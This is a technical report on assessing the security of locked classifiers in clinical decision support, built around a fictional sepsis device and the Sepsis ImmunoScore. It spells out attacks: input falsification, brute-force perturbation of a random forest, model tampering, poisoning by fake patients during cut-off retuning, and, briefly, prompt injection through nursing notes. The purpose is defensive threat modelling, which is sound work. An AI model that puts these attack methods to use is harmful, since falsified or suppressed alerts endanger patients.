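# Security of locked logistic regression, support vector machine and random forest classifiers in clinical decision support

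## What a locked classifier is and how the three models reach a decision

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that uses information about a patient to give a health professional something to act on, such as an alert, a risk estimate or a list of possible diagnoses. The term is used loosely. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeats an older federal list of CDS tools that includes computerised alerts, order sets and documentation templates. The FDA regulates some CDS software as medical devices.

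Many CDS products that make predictions contain a classifier, a model that sorts patients into classes such as "alert" and "no alert". It is often a small model of an old type (logistic regression, a support vector machine or a random forest) that takes a few laboratory values and vital signs as inputs. The manufacturer fits the model on the records of past patients, tests it, fixes its parameters and ships it. An attacker might feed the device false data, alter the device, or copy its contents. How much each attack would achieve depends on the model's arithmetic, which for these three types is simple enough to follow step by step.

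In the United States, CDS software is exempt from the definition of a medical device only if it meets all four statutory criteria. It must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern such as an ECG waveform. It must work on medical information of the kind that clinicians exchange, support a professional's judgement without directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations. FDA considers an alarm that detects sepsis from a patient's data to be a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. None of the criteria concerns the type of model,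 so the same logistic regression can be used in a regulated device and in an exempt tool, and the attacks on its arithmetic are the same in both.

### What locking fixes

FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational resource without regulatory force, defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use, because its parameters or configuration cannot be updated. Parameters are the numbers that training produces, such as the weight a model gives to blood pressure.

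Under this definition, a locked classifier is deterministic and does not change with use. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a deterministic algorithm as one that always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. A model can have one property without the other. A language model that samples its words at random can answer the same question in two ways, even if its parameters are frozen. A classifier that retrains every night on the day's patients is deterministic between retrainings, but the same blood results may trigger an alert on Tuesday and none on Wednesday.

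The opposite of a locked model is a continuously learning, or adaptive, model. FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, an earlier discussion paper, divides adaptation into two stages. The algorithm first learns from new cases, and an update then puts the changed version into service. The paper's examples of locked algorithms are static look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers, so a locked model can be simple or complex.

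The manufacturer of a locked classifier may still collect new data, retrain the model, and release a new locked version. In the final draft of its guidance on risk management for machine-learning devices, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) distinguishes this occasional retraining from continuous learning and includes information security among the risks it addresses. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), says that adaptive models may need considerations beyond its general recommendations. For a security assessment, "locked" therefore means that the parameters are fixed between releases, but new data can influence them at each retraining.

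FDA credits locked models with helping to ensure consistent performance, but a locked classifier that receives a false blood result will give the same wrong answer every time. The definition does not restrict who may type, transmit or replace the inputs. FDA's glossary covers adversarial attacks under a separate entry, robustness, along with noisy data and data drift. The words "cannot be updated" mean that the device has no learning process that would rewrite its parameters in use, but a person with write access to the disk may still be able to rewrite them.

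### Logistic regression

A fictional hospital device warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reads four values from the patient's record: blood lactate, respiratory rate, systolic blood pressure and creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Its first version runs a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of these values and converts it into a probability.

The four inputs have different units, so the device first standardises each one by subtracting the mean of the training patients and dividing by their standard deviation (SD). A standardised value of 1 then means one SD above the mean for any input. The device multiplies each standardised value by its weight, then adds the results and a constant, the intercept, which here is −1.0.

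| Input | Mean | SD | Weight | Example patient | Standardised value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Respiratory rate (breaths/min) | 20 | 5 | 0.7 | 25 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 120 | 20 | −0.8 | 110 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The weight for blood pressure is negative because low pressure is the danger sign, so this patient's below-average pressure raises the total. The decision score, the number that the model computes before any comparison with a cut-off, is

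s = −1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.0 = 1.0.

The logistic function turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.0)) ≈ 0.73.

The cut-off, the fixed value at which the output changes, is a probability of 0.5. Since 0.73 exceeds it, the device alerts. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of exactly 0, so the device could skip the logistic function, check only the sign of s, and produce the same alerts. A patient who is average on all four inputs scores −1.0, a probability of 0.27, so the device does not alert.

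Each input affects the score independently of the others. One extra mmol/L of lactate always adds 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, whatever the blood pressure and however high the lactate already is. The rule also includes no check for implausible values. If someone misplaces a decimal point and enters the lactate of 3.5 as 35, the score rises to 19.9 and the probability is almost exactly 1.

The stored file for this model contains fourteen numbers: four weights, the intercept, four means, four SDs and the cut-off. It holds no individual patient's record, although the means and SDs summarise the training patients as a group. The means and SDs are as much a part of the model as the weights, because changing a mean shifts every score. The rule that fills in missing values is also part of the model. It may be in the program code rather than the file, and an assessor can easily overlook it.

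### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) also computes a score and compares it with a cut-off, but it is trained differently. In its simplest form, the SVM considers the flat boundaries that separate the two classes of training patients and chooses the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training patient. The classes overlap in real patient data, so the usual version lets some training records violate the margin, and a setting called C determines how heavily each violation counts against the margin's width.

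Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, set out the resulting prediction rule. For a linear SVM the score is the familiar weighted sum,

f(x) = w · x + b,

where x is the list of standardised inputs, w the list of weights and b a constant. A score of 0 or more gives one class (here, the alert), and a negative score gives the other. In use, then, a linear SVM has the same form as a logistic regression without the last step, and only training tells the two apart.

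The weights can also be written as a sum over the training records. Training gives each record a number α between 0 and C, and the sum adds together each record's inputs multiplied by its α and its label y (+1 for sepsis, −1 for no sepsis). Most records may receive an α of 0 and drop out of the sum. The rest lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. Biggio and colleagues use "support vector" only for records exactly on the edge and call the others "error vectors". *Support Vector Machines*, a documentation page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, applies "support vector" to any training point that the decision function uses. The broader usage suits a security assessment better because the file contains both kinds.

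A flat boundary often fits clinical data badly. Both very low and very high values of an input can be dangerous, for example, and no single weight can express that. A kernel SVM replaces the plain product of two patients' inputs with a function, the kernel, which corresponds to drawing a flat boundary in a larger space of derived features and produces a curved boundary in the original one. The common radial kernel measures similarity:

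K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ · ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where xᵢ is a support vector, ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two patients in standardised units, and γ controls how fast similarity fades. The score becomes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

The device compares the new patient with every support vector. Support vectors from patients with sepsis raise the score and those from patients without sepsis lower it, with the closest ones having the most effect. If γ is 0.5, a support vector that differs from the new patient by one SD on only one input has a similarity of 0.61. The similarity falls to 0.14 if it differs by one SD on all four inputs, and to 0.01 if it differs by three SDs on only one. No support vector can change the score by more than C, because α cannot exceed C and the radial kernel cannot exceed 1.

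The second version of the fictional device uses a radial-kernel SVM with b = −0.2, so it alerts when the weighted sum over the support vectors reaches 0.2. If a patient resembles none of the support vectors, that sum is practically zero and the device does not alert. This happens when a lactate is mistyped as 35, the same error that gave a probability of sepsis close to 1 in the logistic regression version. The value is 22 SDs above the mean, so every similarity is practically zero and the SVM's score is about −0.2.

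According to scikit-learn's documentation, SVMs do not provide probability estimates directly, and the library calculates them using computationally intensive five-fold cross-validation. If a device displays a percentage next to an SVM's alert, someone has fitted an additional step to convert the SVM's score into a probability, and an assessor must protect and check that step's parameters too.

A linear SVM can be stored as just its weights and b, since the sum over training records needs computing only once. An SVM with a radial kernel cannot be reduced this way, so its file must keep the standardisation constants, γ, b and, for each support vector, the product αᵢyᵢ and the patient's four standardised values. The constants can be used to convert those values back to the original measurements. For example, a stored lactate of 1.0 times the SD of 1.5, plus the mean of 2.0, gives 3.5 mmol/L.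 Even if the file contains no names, it contains patients' measurements and, through the sign of αᵢyᵢ, their diagnoses. Some software, including the common SVM library LIBSVM, saves the support vectors for linear models too, so it is worth opening the file before concluding from the model's type that it holds no patient records.

### Random forests

At each branching point, a decision tree compares one input with a split value and sends the patient left or right, until the patient reaches a leaf. One tree in a sepsis device might send patients with lactate above 2.9 to the right, then those with a respiratory rate above 23 to the right again, into a leaf where 14 of 20 training patients had sepsis. The example patient, with a lactate of 3.5 and a respiratory rate of 25, reaches that leaf, so this tree votes for an alert.

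A single tree is unstable because changing a few training patients can produce quite different splits. A random forest combines many trees. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the patients and considers a random selection of the inputs at each split, so the trees make different errors. scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods* explains that averaging cancels out some of these errors. The randomness occurs only during training. Once training ends, the splits are fixed, and a random forest is as deterministic as a logistic regression.

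A random forest can combine its trees' outputs in two ways. In the original method, each tree votes for one class, while scikit-learn averages the trees' probabilities. The results can differ. If three trees give probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 for an alert, the vote is two to one against it, but the average is 0.57, which passes a cut-off of 0.5. An assessor needs to know which rule a device uses, because under voting a tree with a probability of 0.51 counts as much towards an alert as one with a probability of 1.

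The third version of the fictional device is a forest of 100 trees with simple voting. The decision score is the number of votes for an alert, and the cut-off is 50. For the example patient, 58 trees vote for an alert, eight more than the cut-off, so the device alerts.

A forest's output changes in steps. Raising the lactate from 3.5 to 3.6 has no effect unless some tree has a split value between the two, in which case the votes may change. The mistyped 35 has the same effect as any other lactate above the highest split value for lactate. Standardisation is unnecessary because the comparison at each split works equally well in raw units.

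The random forest file is a set of tables, one for each tree. Each branching point has an entry with the input to compare, the split value and the addresses of the two branches. Each leaf holds the counts or proportions of the classes among the training patients who reached it. A tree with six levels of comparisons has up to 63 split values and 64 leaves, so 100 such trees hold up to 6,300 split values. The leaves describe small numbers of training patients, sometimes perhaps just one, although the file contains no complete patient record.

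### What an attacker can change or learn

A validation study measures how well a classifier performs on patients similar to those it will be used on. It assumes that training and operational data come from the same distribution, which Biggio and colleagues call stationarity. An attacker deliberately breaks that assumption, so good accuracy on a test set is weak evidence of security. Biggio and colleagues sort attacks on learning systems into poisoning, evasion and privacy breaches. Their cases come from malware detection and similar fields. Attacks on a medical device require a slightly wider set of terms, because many people handle its data and someone might edit the file that stores its model.

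Two terms describe attacks on the input, and both leave the model as it was:

- **Input falsification** makes a patient's data untrue before they reach the model, by any means and by any amount. If another patient's lactate of 1.1 replaces the example patient's 3.5, the logistic regression scores −0.44, the probability falls to 0.39, and the alert disappears.
- A **crafted perturbation** is a small input change that an attacker computes or searches for in order to change the output; the research literature also speaks of evasion and adversarial examples. How small is small depends on the **perturbation budget**, the largest change that an analysis allows the attacker, which the analyst must state for each input.

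Every crafted perturbation is a falsification. It has a separate name because the attacker calculates the change, and can therefore succeed with one that no one would notice.

Attacks on the model differ by when they happen:

- **Poisoning** alters training data or labels so that the fitted model behaves as the attacker wants.
- **Model tampering** alters the stored model, its cut-offs or its preprocessing after training. Raising the fictional device's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 would silence the example patient without touching a weight.

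The remaining attacks change nothing and take information out:

- **Model extraction** rebuilds a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries.
- **Training-data reconstruction** recovers training records from a model or its outputs; for someone who holds a radial-kernel SVM's file, it takes no more than the multiplication and addition shown earlier.
- **Membership inference** works out whether a given person's record was in the training data, which can itself disclose a diagnosis if all the training patients came from, say, an HIV clinic.

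How hard these attacks are depends heavily on what the attacker knows. With **white-box access**, the attacker knows the model's parameters, which for the logistic regression above are fourteen numbers. With **black-box access**, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, some of which disclose more than others. An observer who sees "0.73" on a screen can calculate that the decision score is about 1.0, but one who sees only "alert" learns just which side of the cut-off the patient fell on.

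## Mapping the device and the people who can reach it

The models described so far take their inputs as given. In a hospital, those inputs first pass through several other systems, and the scores pass through more software before they appear on screen. An assessor should map this whole path before studying any attack, because many people can access some part of it without accessing the model.

Security engineers call this work threat modelling. The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), written with FDA funding by the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), organises it around four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the work was good enough. The playbook does not prescribe a method. Its main example is a fictional ankle monitor that sends readings by Bluetooth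 to a phone app, which uploads them to a cloud service for analysis. The app can also wipe the monitor's data and update its firmware, so a map of the device needs to show commands as well as readings.

Assessors usually draw a data flow diagram, with boxes for people and programs, symbols for stored data, and arrows for data moving between them. For each arrow and store, they record who could read, change, delete or delay the data.

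### The path through a real device

Public documents describe the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, in enough detail to map the device. A clinician orders it along with a blood culture for an adult with suspected infection and receives a single result, as with a laboratory test. The medical-software consultancy Innolitics provides a transcript of FDA's decision summary on its page *Sepsis ImmunoScore*. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, gives the developers' own account. The first two columns of the table below come from these sources. The third is an inference from how hospitals and cloud services usually work and does not describe Prenosis's actual access controls.

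| Stage | What happens | Who might change or read data there |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Staff record age and six vital signs; analysers produce fifteen blood results | Patient, nurse, laboratory staff |
| Hospital record | The record system stores the values with their times | Anyone with an account; record administrators |
| Link to the cloud | Measurements stream to the device | Interface and network staff; an intruder on the link |
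| Trigger logic | Software selects one reading per input and waits for the 12 required ones | Developer and hosting staff; an intruder with their access |
| Imputation | Further models estimate any of the other 10 inputs that are missing | The same |
| Random forest | 1,000 trees each give a probability, and the device averages them | The same |
| Calibration | A small logistic regression rescales the average | The same |
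| Cut-offs | 12.2, 30.6 and 87.2 divide a 0–100 score into four categories | The same |
| Explanation | Software estimates how much each input raised or lowered the score | The same |
| Display | The hospital record or a web page shows the result | Every user who can open the patient's chart; record administrators |

The trigger logic also selects which readings the model uses. Bhargava and colleagues list a look-back window for each input: six hours for vital signs, 24 hours for blood tests and a year for age. If the window contains several readings, the device takes the lowest blood pressure and oxygen saturation, the highest temperature, heart rate and respiratory rate, and the most recent blood results. If a required value is still missing three and a half hours after the order, the screen shows "No Result". Deleting or delaying a value therefore counts as a change on the map, even though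 no false number enters the model.

Under selection rules like these, some false readings reach the model and others don't. Suppose the fictional sepsis device used the highest respiratory rate from the last six hours. One false reading of 40 would reach the model even if every true reading was 16, but one false reading of 16 would have no effect if the window also held a true reading of 30. If the device used the most recent reading instead, a false reading would reach the model whenever it was the last to arrive, whether it was too high or too low.

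The device requires twelve inputs: the six vital signs, white cells, platelets, urea nitrogen, creatinine, and two markers of infection and inflammation, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein. It can estimate the other ten, including lactate, by bag imputation, in which a separate set of trees predicts each missing input from those present. The map therefore needs arrows from the measured inputs to the estimated ones. In any device built this way, a false value can affect the score both directly and through the estimates that depend on it.

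The forest averages its trees' probabilities instead of counting their votes. During training, the algorithm chose each split using eight randomly selected inputs, and a minimum node size of 13 limited how finely a tree could divide the patients. The developers locked the algorithm after it performed acceptably on a separate tuning set.

A second path leads from the training hospitals to the released model. Bhargava and colleagues trained on 2,366 patient encounters from three hospitals. They extracted the records offline, an outside laboratory measured procalcitonin and C-reactive protein in blood samples, and an automated procedure labeled the records using a standard definition of sepsis. The map should include each of these steps because someone could poison the training data there, perhaps years before the device reaches a ward.

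An assessor should compare sources while drawing the map, because even good sources contain errors. The text of the developers' paper lists eleven mandatory measurements and omits temperature, but the paper's table marks temperature as mandatory, as does FDA's record. A map based on the text alone would have the wrong rule for a missing temperature.

The public record contains much less about security than about design. Innolitics' summary has one line on cybersecurity, listing a threat model, a software bill of materials (an inventory of the device's software components) and "adversarial example mitigation". It does not explain what the mitigation is or which attacks it addresses, so anyone assessing the device's security still has reason to ask the manufacturer for the threat model itself. FDA's order classifying the device (FDA, 2024) lists poor input quality and missing inputs as risks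 to health and requires tests of how the output responds to changed and missing inputs. The order does not mention deliberate interference or cybersecurity. FDA covers those in its premarket cybersecurity guidance, which has a chapter on the legal requirements for "cyber devices", including a software bill of materials.

### Parts that are easy to leave off

Analysts who think of the device as "the model" tend to miss the small pieces around it. The fictional sepsis device illustrates what each of these pieces can do.

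Laboratories report creatinine in mg/dL or in µmol/L, and the value in µmol/L is about 88 times larger. The fictional device expects mg/dL. If someone removes the unit conversion from the hospital's interface, an average patient's 1.2 arrives as 106. That value is 131 standard deviations above the mean and adds 65 to the logistic regression's score. Every patient then triggers an alert, although the model file is untouched and the laboratory's result is correct. The conversion often runs on a hospital system that the device manufacturer does not control, so the map has to show which organisation owns it.

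Changes to imputation values are harder to notice. Suppose the logistic regression version fills in a missing lactate with the training mean of 2.0. Without a lactate result, the example patient scores 0.1 and still triggers an alert. If someone changes the stored 2.0 to 0.5, the score falls to −0.8 and the alert disappears. Patients with a measured lactate get the same scores as before, so testing on complete records would not reveal the change.

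Calibration can be as small as two numbers. The method in the ImmunoScore, Platt calibration, fits a logistic regression with the forest's raw output as its only input. Suppose the fictional forest used

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(6v − 3))),

where v is the share of trees that vote for an alert, and alerted at a probability of 0.5. The example patient's 58 votes out of 100 give a probability of 0.62. If the 3 becomes a 4, the same votes give 0.37, and the device now needs 67 votes to alert, where 50 used to be enough. The order of patients from lowest to highest risk does not change. The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of accuracy, depends only on that order, so it would not change either. A check on a calibrated device has to compare the probabilities themselves.

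Cut-offs need attention because small differences in a score matter near them. When Prenosis compared fresh and frozen blood samples, three patients moved to a neighbouring ImmunoScore category, although their scores differed by less than 0.4 points. A hospital may also copy a cut-off into its record system to decide which results trigger a pop-up message. Whoever maintains that system can then, without touching the device, change when staff receive a warning.

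The code that explains a score is a second program that reads the same inputs as the classifier. The ImmunoScore uses SHAP values, which divide the difference between a patient's score and the average training score among the inputs. The screen separates the inputs that raised the risk from those that lowered it. Exact SHAP values take too long to compute, so the software estimates them with 100 rounds of simulation from a fixed random seed. Innolitics summarises reproducibility tests in which agreement (1 is perfect) was above 0.90 for the ten most important inputs and lowest for temperature, where it was above 0.5. A clinician may dismiss a correct score because the listed reasons look absurd, so someone who alters only the explanation can still affect care. SHAP also needs reference data, which here come from the training set. For any device with such a display, the assessor should ask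 whether the running software holds patient records for this purpose, since the assessor cannot tell this from the model type alone.

### Who could attack, and from where

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on medical AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) sort attackers by identity and consider each one's access, knowledge and goals. They list patients, medical practitioners, suppliers of machine-learning services, outside healthcare organisations such as insurers, and a combined group of criminals and competitors. They do not separately list hospital staff who work away from patients, such as interface engineers, although these staff appear at several important points on the map. The table below adds them, separates criminals from competitors, and adapts the access and motives to a classifier of laboratory values and vital signs.

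| Attacker | Access | Knowledge of the model | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Own measurements and answers; home readings in telemedicine | Public documents at most | Faster treatment; avoiding a stigmatising diagnosis |
| Clinician | Enters values, orders tests, sees scores and sometimes explanations | Black-box | Billing for unnecessary treatment; fewer alerts to answer |
| Hospital insider | Records, messages, conversion tables; the model file if the device runs on site | Black-box, or white-box on site | Grudge, bribe, curiosity about a patient |
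| Supplier | Model, calibration, cut-offs, often training data | White-box | Using patient data without permission; hiding a defect |
| Payer | Little of its own; would need a partner | Little | Lower costs |
| Competitor | Publications, perhaps a test account or purchased copy | Partial, helped by expertise in the field | Copying the product or discrediting it |
| Outside criminal | Whatever a break-in provides | Little at first, possibly white-box later | Ransom; sale of patient data |

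An attacker's motive determines which error they want. Chang and colleagues suggest that a patient might seek a false negative to avoid stigma or a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list. For a sepsis alert, wanting faster care seems the more plausible motive, since a patient in an emergency department has little reason to hide sepsis. For a classifier that screens for HIV or alcohol misuse, avoiding stigma might be more common. The assessor should redo this column for each device.

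Chang and colleagues treat suppliers as usually "honest-but-curious", meaning that they leave the model intact but may look at data they should not see. The assumption is convenient because a dishonest supplier could alter nearly everything between the incoming data and the displayed result. Assessors should still record it as an assumption and give a reason for it. It also does not cover a criminal who gains a supplier's access by stealing its password.

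Attackers can also work together. According to Chang and colleagues, insurers may have the strongest financial incentive of anyone but little access, so they would probably need a partner. An assessor who scores each row of the table separately would rate the insurer as harmless. The assessor should therefore also consider pairs, such as an insurer with money and a record administrator with write access.

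### From the map to hazards

A map with names on it can produce hundreds of possible attacks. System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) narrows them down by starting from harm to patients. It builds on a theory that explains accidents by inadequate control over a system and does not require any part to have broken. The analyst draws the system as layers of controllers, each of which constrains the layer below and receives information back. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, set out five steps, which for the fictional sepsis device might run as follows:

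1. Identify unacceptable losses, such as a patient's death from sepsis after late treatment.
2. Identify hazards that could lead to them. Here, the device shows no alert for a patient whose true values would produce one.
3. List the control actions. The device alerts a nurse, the nurse calls a doctor, and the doctor orders antibiotics.
4. Define when each action is unsafe. An alert is unsafe if it is absent when the patient has sepsis, if it appears on another patient's chart, or if it arrives hours late.
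5. Set constraints that would prevent this, for example that the device must never use a lactate result without confirming whose blood it came from.

The analyst then looks for ways someone on the attacker list could break each constraint. For example, an attacker could swap the labels on two patients' blood tubes. The analyser, network and model would all still work correctly, but each patient would get a score based on the other's blood, and a search for faulty parts would miss the attack. However, STPA-Sec does not estimate how likely an attack is, and it covers only the parts the analyst has drawn.

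In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) manually reviewed 15 FDA-authorised devices. They judged 11 to be susceptible to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds false inputs to the model, often through a weakness in a connected product such as a camera, glucose meter or phone. The possible consequences ranged from loss of vision to death. The review examined designs and published weaknesses, so the figure does not count successful attacks. A sample of 15 devices also cannot give a reliable rate for a field of more than a thousand.

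The review lists a regularised logistic regression for BrainScope, which assesses brain injuries, and an SVM for the Tissue of Origin test, which helps to diagnose tumours. It lists no random forest among its 15 devices. Model types are often hard to establish from outside, and Mitra and colleagues mark eight of the 15 as best guesses, although not these two. An assessor of either product should still confirm the model type in the manufacturer's FDA documents. For both devices, the review gives the internet as the only entry point and cites no specific weakness there. It cites one for eleven other devices, the same number it calls susceptible, so BrainScope and the Tissue of Origin test appear to be among the remaining four. This reflects what the reviewers found about connected equipment and is not evidence that logistic regression or an SVM resists false inputs.

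Hallajiyan and colleagues built SAMD, a tool that automates part of this analysis. It extracts the technologies named in a device's documents and looks each one up in a public database of known software vulnerabilities. It then uses a language model to identify the entries that could let an attacker insert false data and to write an attack scenario for each. Hallajiyan and colleagues tested SAMD on five FDA-cleared devices, for insulin dosing, bone density, diabetic eye disease, embryo selection and vital signs from video. Analyzing the eye-disease device took about three minutes with SAMD, compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand.

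The tool found all 30 technologies that the documents named, but the documents are incomplete because manufacturers keep many technologies confidential. The database search returned 165 vulnerabilities. SAMD flagged 57 as relevant, and manual review confirmed 36, a precision of 63.2%. More than a third of the warnings were therefore false, and for two devices more than half were. To look for misses, the researchers checked 22 of the 108 rejected entries and found none that were relevant. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if 12 of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would still have included none of them about one time in twenty.

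Hallajiyan and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy for the attack scenarios, averaged across five devices. Four devices scored 100%, and the eye-disease device scored 76.5%. That device accounted for 17 of the 36 scenarios, so counting each scenario equally gives an accuracy of about 89%. Two other language models judged the scenarios, and the researchers recommend a final human review.

The search also took only the ten most recent vulnerabilities for each technology, so it could miss an older flaw in an unpatched hospital computer. A more important limitation for a device that reads laboratory values and vital signs is that a vulnerability database lists only software flaws. It has no entry for a nurse with a valid password who types a false respiratory rate, or for an administrator who edits a conversion table as part of the job. The assessor has to use the map to add those routes.

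## Deciding which attacks can be ruled out

The map of a device usually shows more possible attacks than anyone can analyse in depth, and some of them cannot work on a locked classifier. For example, nobody can corrupt the fictional sepsis device by sending it misleading cases, because it does not learn from the cases it receives. Ruling out such attacks leaves more time for the rest. But if assessors rule out an attack by mistake, the error is hard to catch later because nobody tests that attack.

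### Three questions for each attack

For every attack, the assessor asks what access it requires, whether anyone has that access after release, and whether the attack could change a patient's result or only reveal information.

The assessor should describe the access an attack needs as a specific ability, such as "can write to the stored cut-off", because "insider access" is too vague to check. Poisoning through use needs a process that turns data received after release into new parameters. Input falsification needs only the ability to affect one value on its way to the model.

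The map shows who has each kind of access, including intruders who steal someone else's and partners who combine theirs. Two recommendations in FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's final guidance for manufacturers, make it harder to argue that nobody has a given kind of access. FDA advises manufacturers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay data packets. For the sepsis device, altering a packet could falsify a lactate result, dropping it could leave the value missing, and replaying it could present yesterday's result as today's. FDA also advises manufacturers to judge a security risk by how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past incidents cannot show how probable a deliberate attack is. Manufacturers therefore shouldn't rule out an attack because no one has ever attacked a similar device.

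For the third question, a result that never arrives counts as a changed result, because a missing sepsis alert can delay treatment just as a false "no alert" can.

The answers lead to one of five outcomes. If the attack needs a learning process that the device lacks, locking rules it out. If it needs a kind of input that the model cannot process, the model type rules it out. If people had the necessary access only before release, the attack belongs in the assessment of development. An attack that someone can still carry out is a privacy or property matter if it only reveals information, and a threat to the device's results if it could change or withhold them. The table shows the outcomes for the fictional device, running on a hospital's own server.

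| Attack | Access it needs | Who has it after release | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning through use, feedback or federated updates | A process that turns new data into new parameters | Nobody; the device has no such process | Could change results | Removed by locking |
| Prompt injection | A model that processes text as instructions | Nobody; the model takes four numbers | Could change results | Removed by the model type |
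| Poisoning before release | Write access to training data or labels | Nobody can still affect this version | Changes results for as long as the version is in use | Moved to development |
| Model extraction | Many queries and their outputs, or a copy of the file | Users, server administrators, the supplier, a thief | Reveals the model | Privacy or property matter |
| Membership inference | A person's data and the model's outputs or file | The same people | Reveals whether the person was in the training data | Privacy or property matter |
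| Input falsification | The ability to affect one input value | Patients, nurses, laboratory and interface staff, intruders | Changes results | Still live |
| Crafted perturbation | The same, plus the model or a way to query it | Some insiders, the supplier, anyone with a copy of the model | Changes results | Still live |
| Model tampering | Write access to the model, cut-offs or preprocessing | Server administrators, the supplier, intruders | Can change results for every patient | Still live |
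| Loss of service | The ability to stop or delay the data or the software | Network staff, administrators, intruders | Withholds results | Still live |

A device is not locked if it accepts updates from federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only parameter changes to a central server.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a language model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. A logistic regression, SVM or forest that takes four numbers cannot process a sentence, so prompt injection can be ruled out for the classifier, though not necessarily for the whole product. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices lists open-ended inputs as one feature that may distinguish those devices from other AI devices, according to the summary in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach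 For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. If the manufacturer adds a language model that extracts the respiratory rate from nursing notes, an instruction planted in the notes might change the number that reaches the classifier.

An attack made during development still matters after the model is locked. If someone altered the labels of training patients three years ago, every copy of the released model contains the effect, even though the opportunity to make the change has ended. The assessor therefore needs evidence from the time of training, such as who could edit the records and how the manufacturer checked the labels. FDA recommends that the threat model include risks from the supply chain, manufacturing and updates, which a traditional safety assessment might overlook.

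Attacks that only reveal information may be another team's responsibility. FDA excludes business and reputational risks from its assessment of safety and effectiveness, so a stolen model may be more of a legal matter for the manufacturer than a regulatory one. However, FDA lists confidentiality among its security objectives, and privacy law may protect patient records inside a stolen file. Extraction can also enable a more harmful attack, because someone with a copy of the model can use it to craft a perturbation without sending suspicious queries to the hospital. If extraction is feasible, the assessor should assume white-box access when analysing perturbations.

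### Why a missing gradient excludes nothing

Many published attacks on classifiers use the gradient, which measures how much the score would rise or fall if each input changed by a tiny amount. A random forest's score changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker cannot use it to choose which input to change. Forests are still not immune to crafted perturbations, although people often conclude that they are.

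An attacker can try different values. The example patient has 58 votes for an alert. If nine of those trees switched their votes when the lactate was 3.3 instead of 3.5, the count would fall to 49 and the alert would disappear. Suppose the perturbation budget lets each value move in either direction, by up to 0.3 mmol/L for lactate, 2 breaths per minute for respiratory rate, 5 mmHg for blood pressure and 0.1 mg/dL for creatinine. In the steps staff normally use to record these values, that gives 7 × 5 × 11 × 3 = 1,155 combinations. An ordinary computer with a copy of the forest can check them all in well under a minute.

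The missing gradient blocks one way of finding a perturbation. To rule out the perturbation itself, an assessor would have to show that no change within the budget alters the output, or that nobody can make such a change. An assessor makes the same mistake by dismissing input falsification because the network link is encrypted. Encryption can stop an intruder on the link from altering a value, but it can't stop a nurse from typing a false value before the data reaches the link.

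### Changes that void an exclusion

The exclusion of poisoning through use depends on every stored number staying fixed, including the numbers outside the model file. Hospitals and manufacturers have good reasons to adjust those numbers. If they use data collected after release to do so, anyone who can falsify that data can influence the device. Five kinds of change deserve a check:

- Site recalibration, in which a hospital refits the calibration step on its own patients. False outcomes in those records shift the probabilities that the device reports.
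- Cut-off tuning, in which staff or software move the cut-off to suit local patients or workload.
- Refreshed imputation statistics, in which the device takes its replacement for a missing value from recent patients.
- Retraining under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the manufacturer fits new parameters to new data under a plan that FDA has authorised.
- Clinicians' feedback used as labels. If pressing "dismiss" marks a patient as "no sepsis" in the next training set, staff who dismiss alerts to save time will mislabel patients without meaning any harm.

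An attacker can do serious damage through cut-off tuning even if no model weight changes. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, and software resets the cut-off each month so that the top 10% of last month's scores, normally 100 patients, would have triggered an alert. An attacker registers 50 fake patients with extreme values, raising the total to 1,050 and the top 10% to 105. The fake patients take 50 of those places, so the new cut-off is the 55th-highest score among real patients. Next month, if the real patients are similar, the device alerts for about 55 of them instead of 100.

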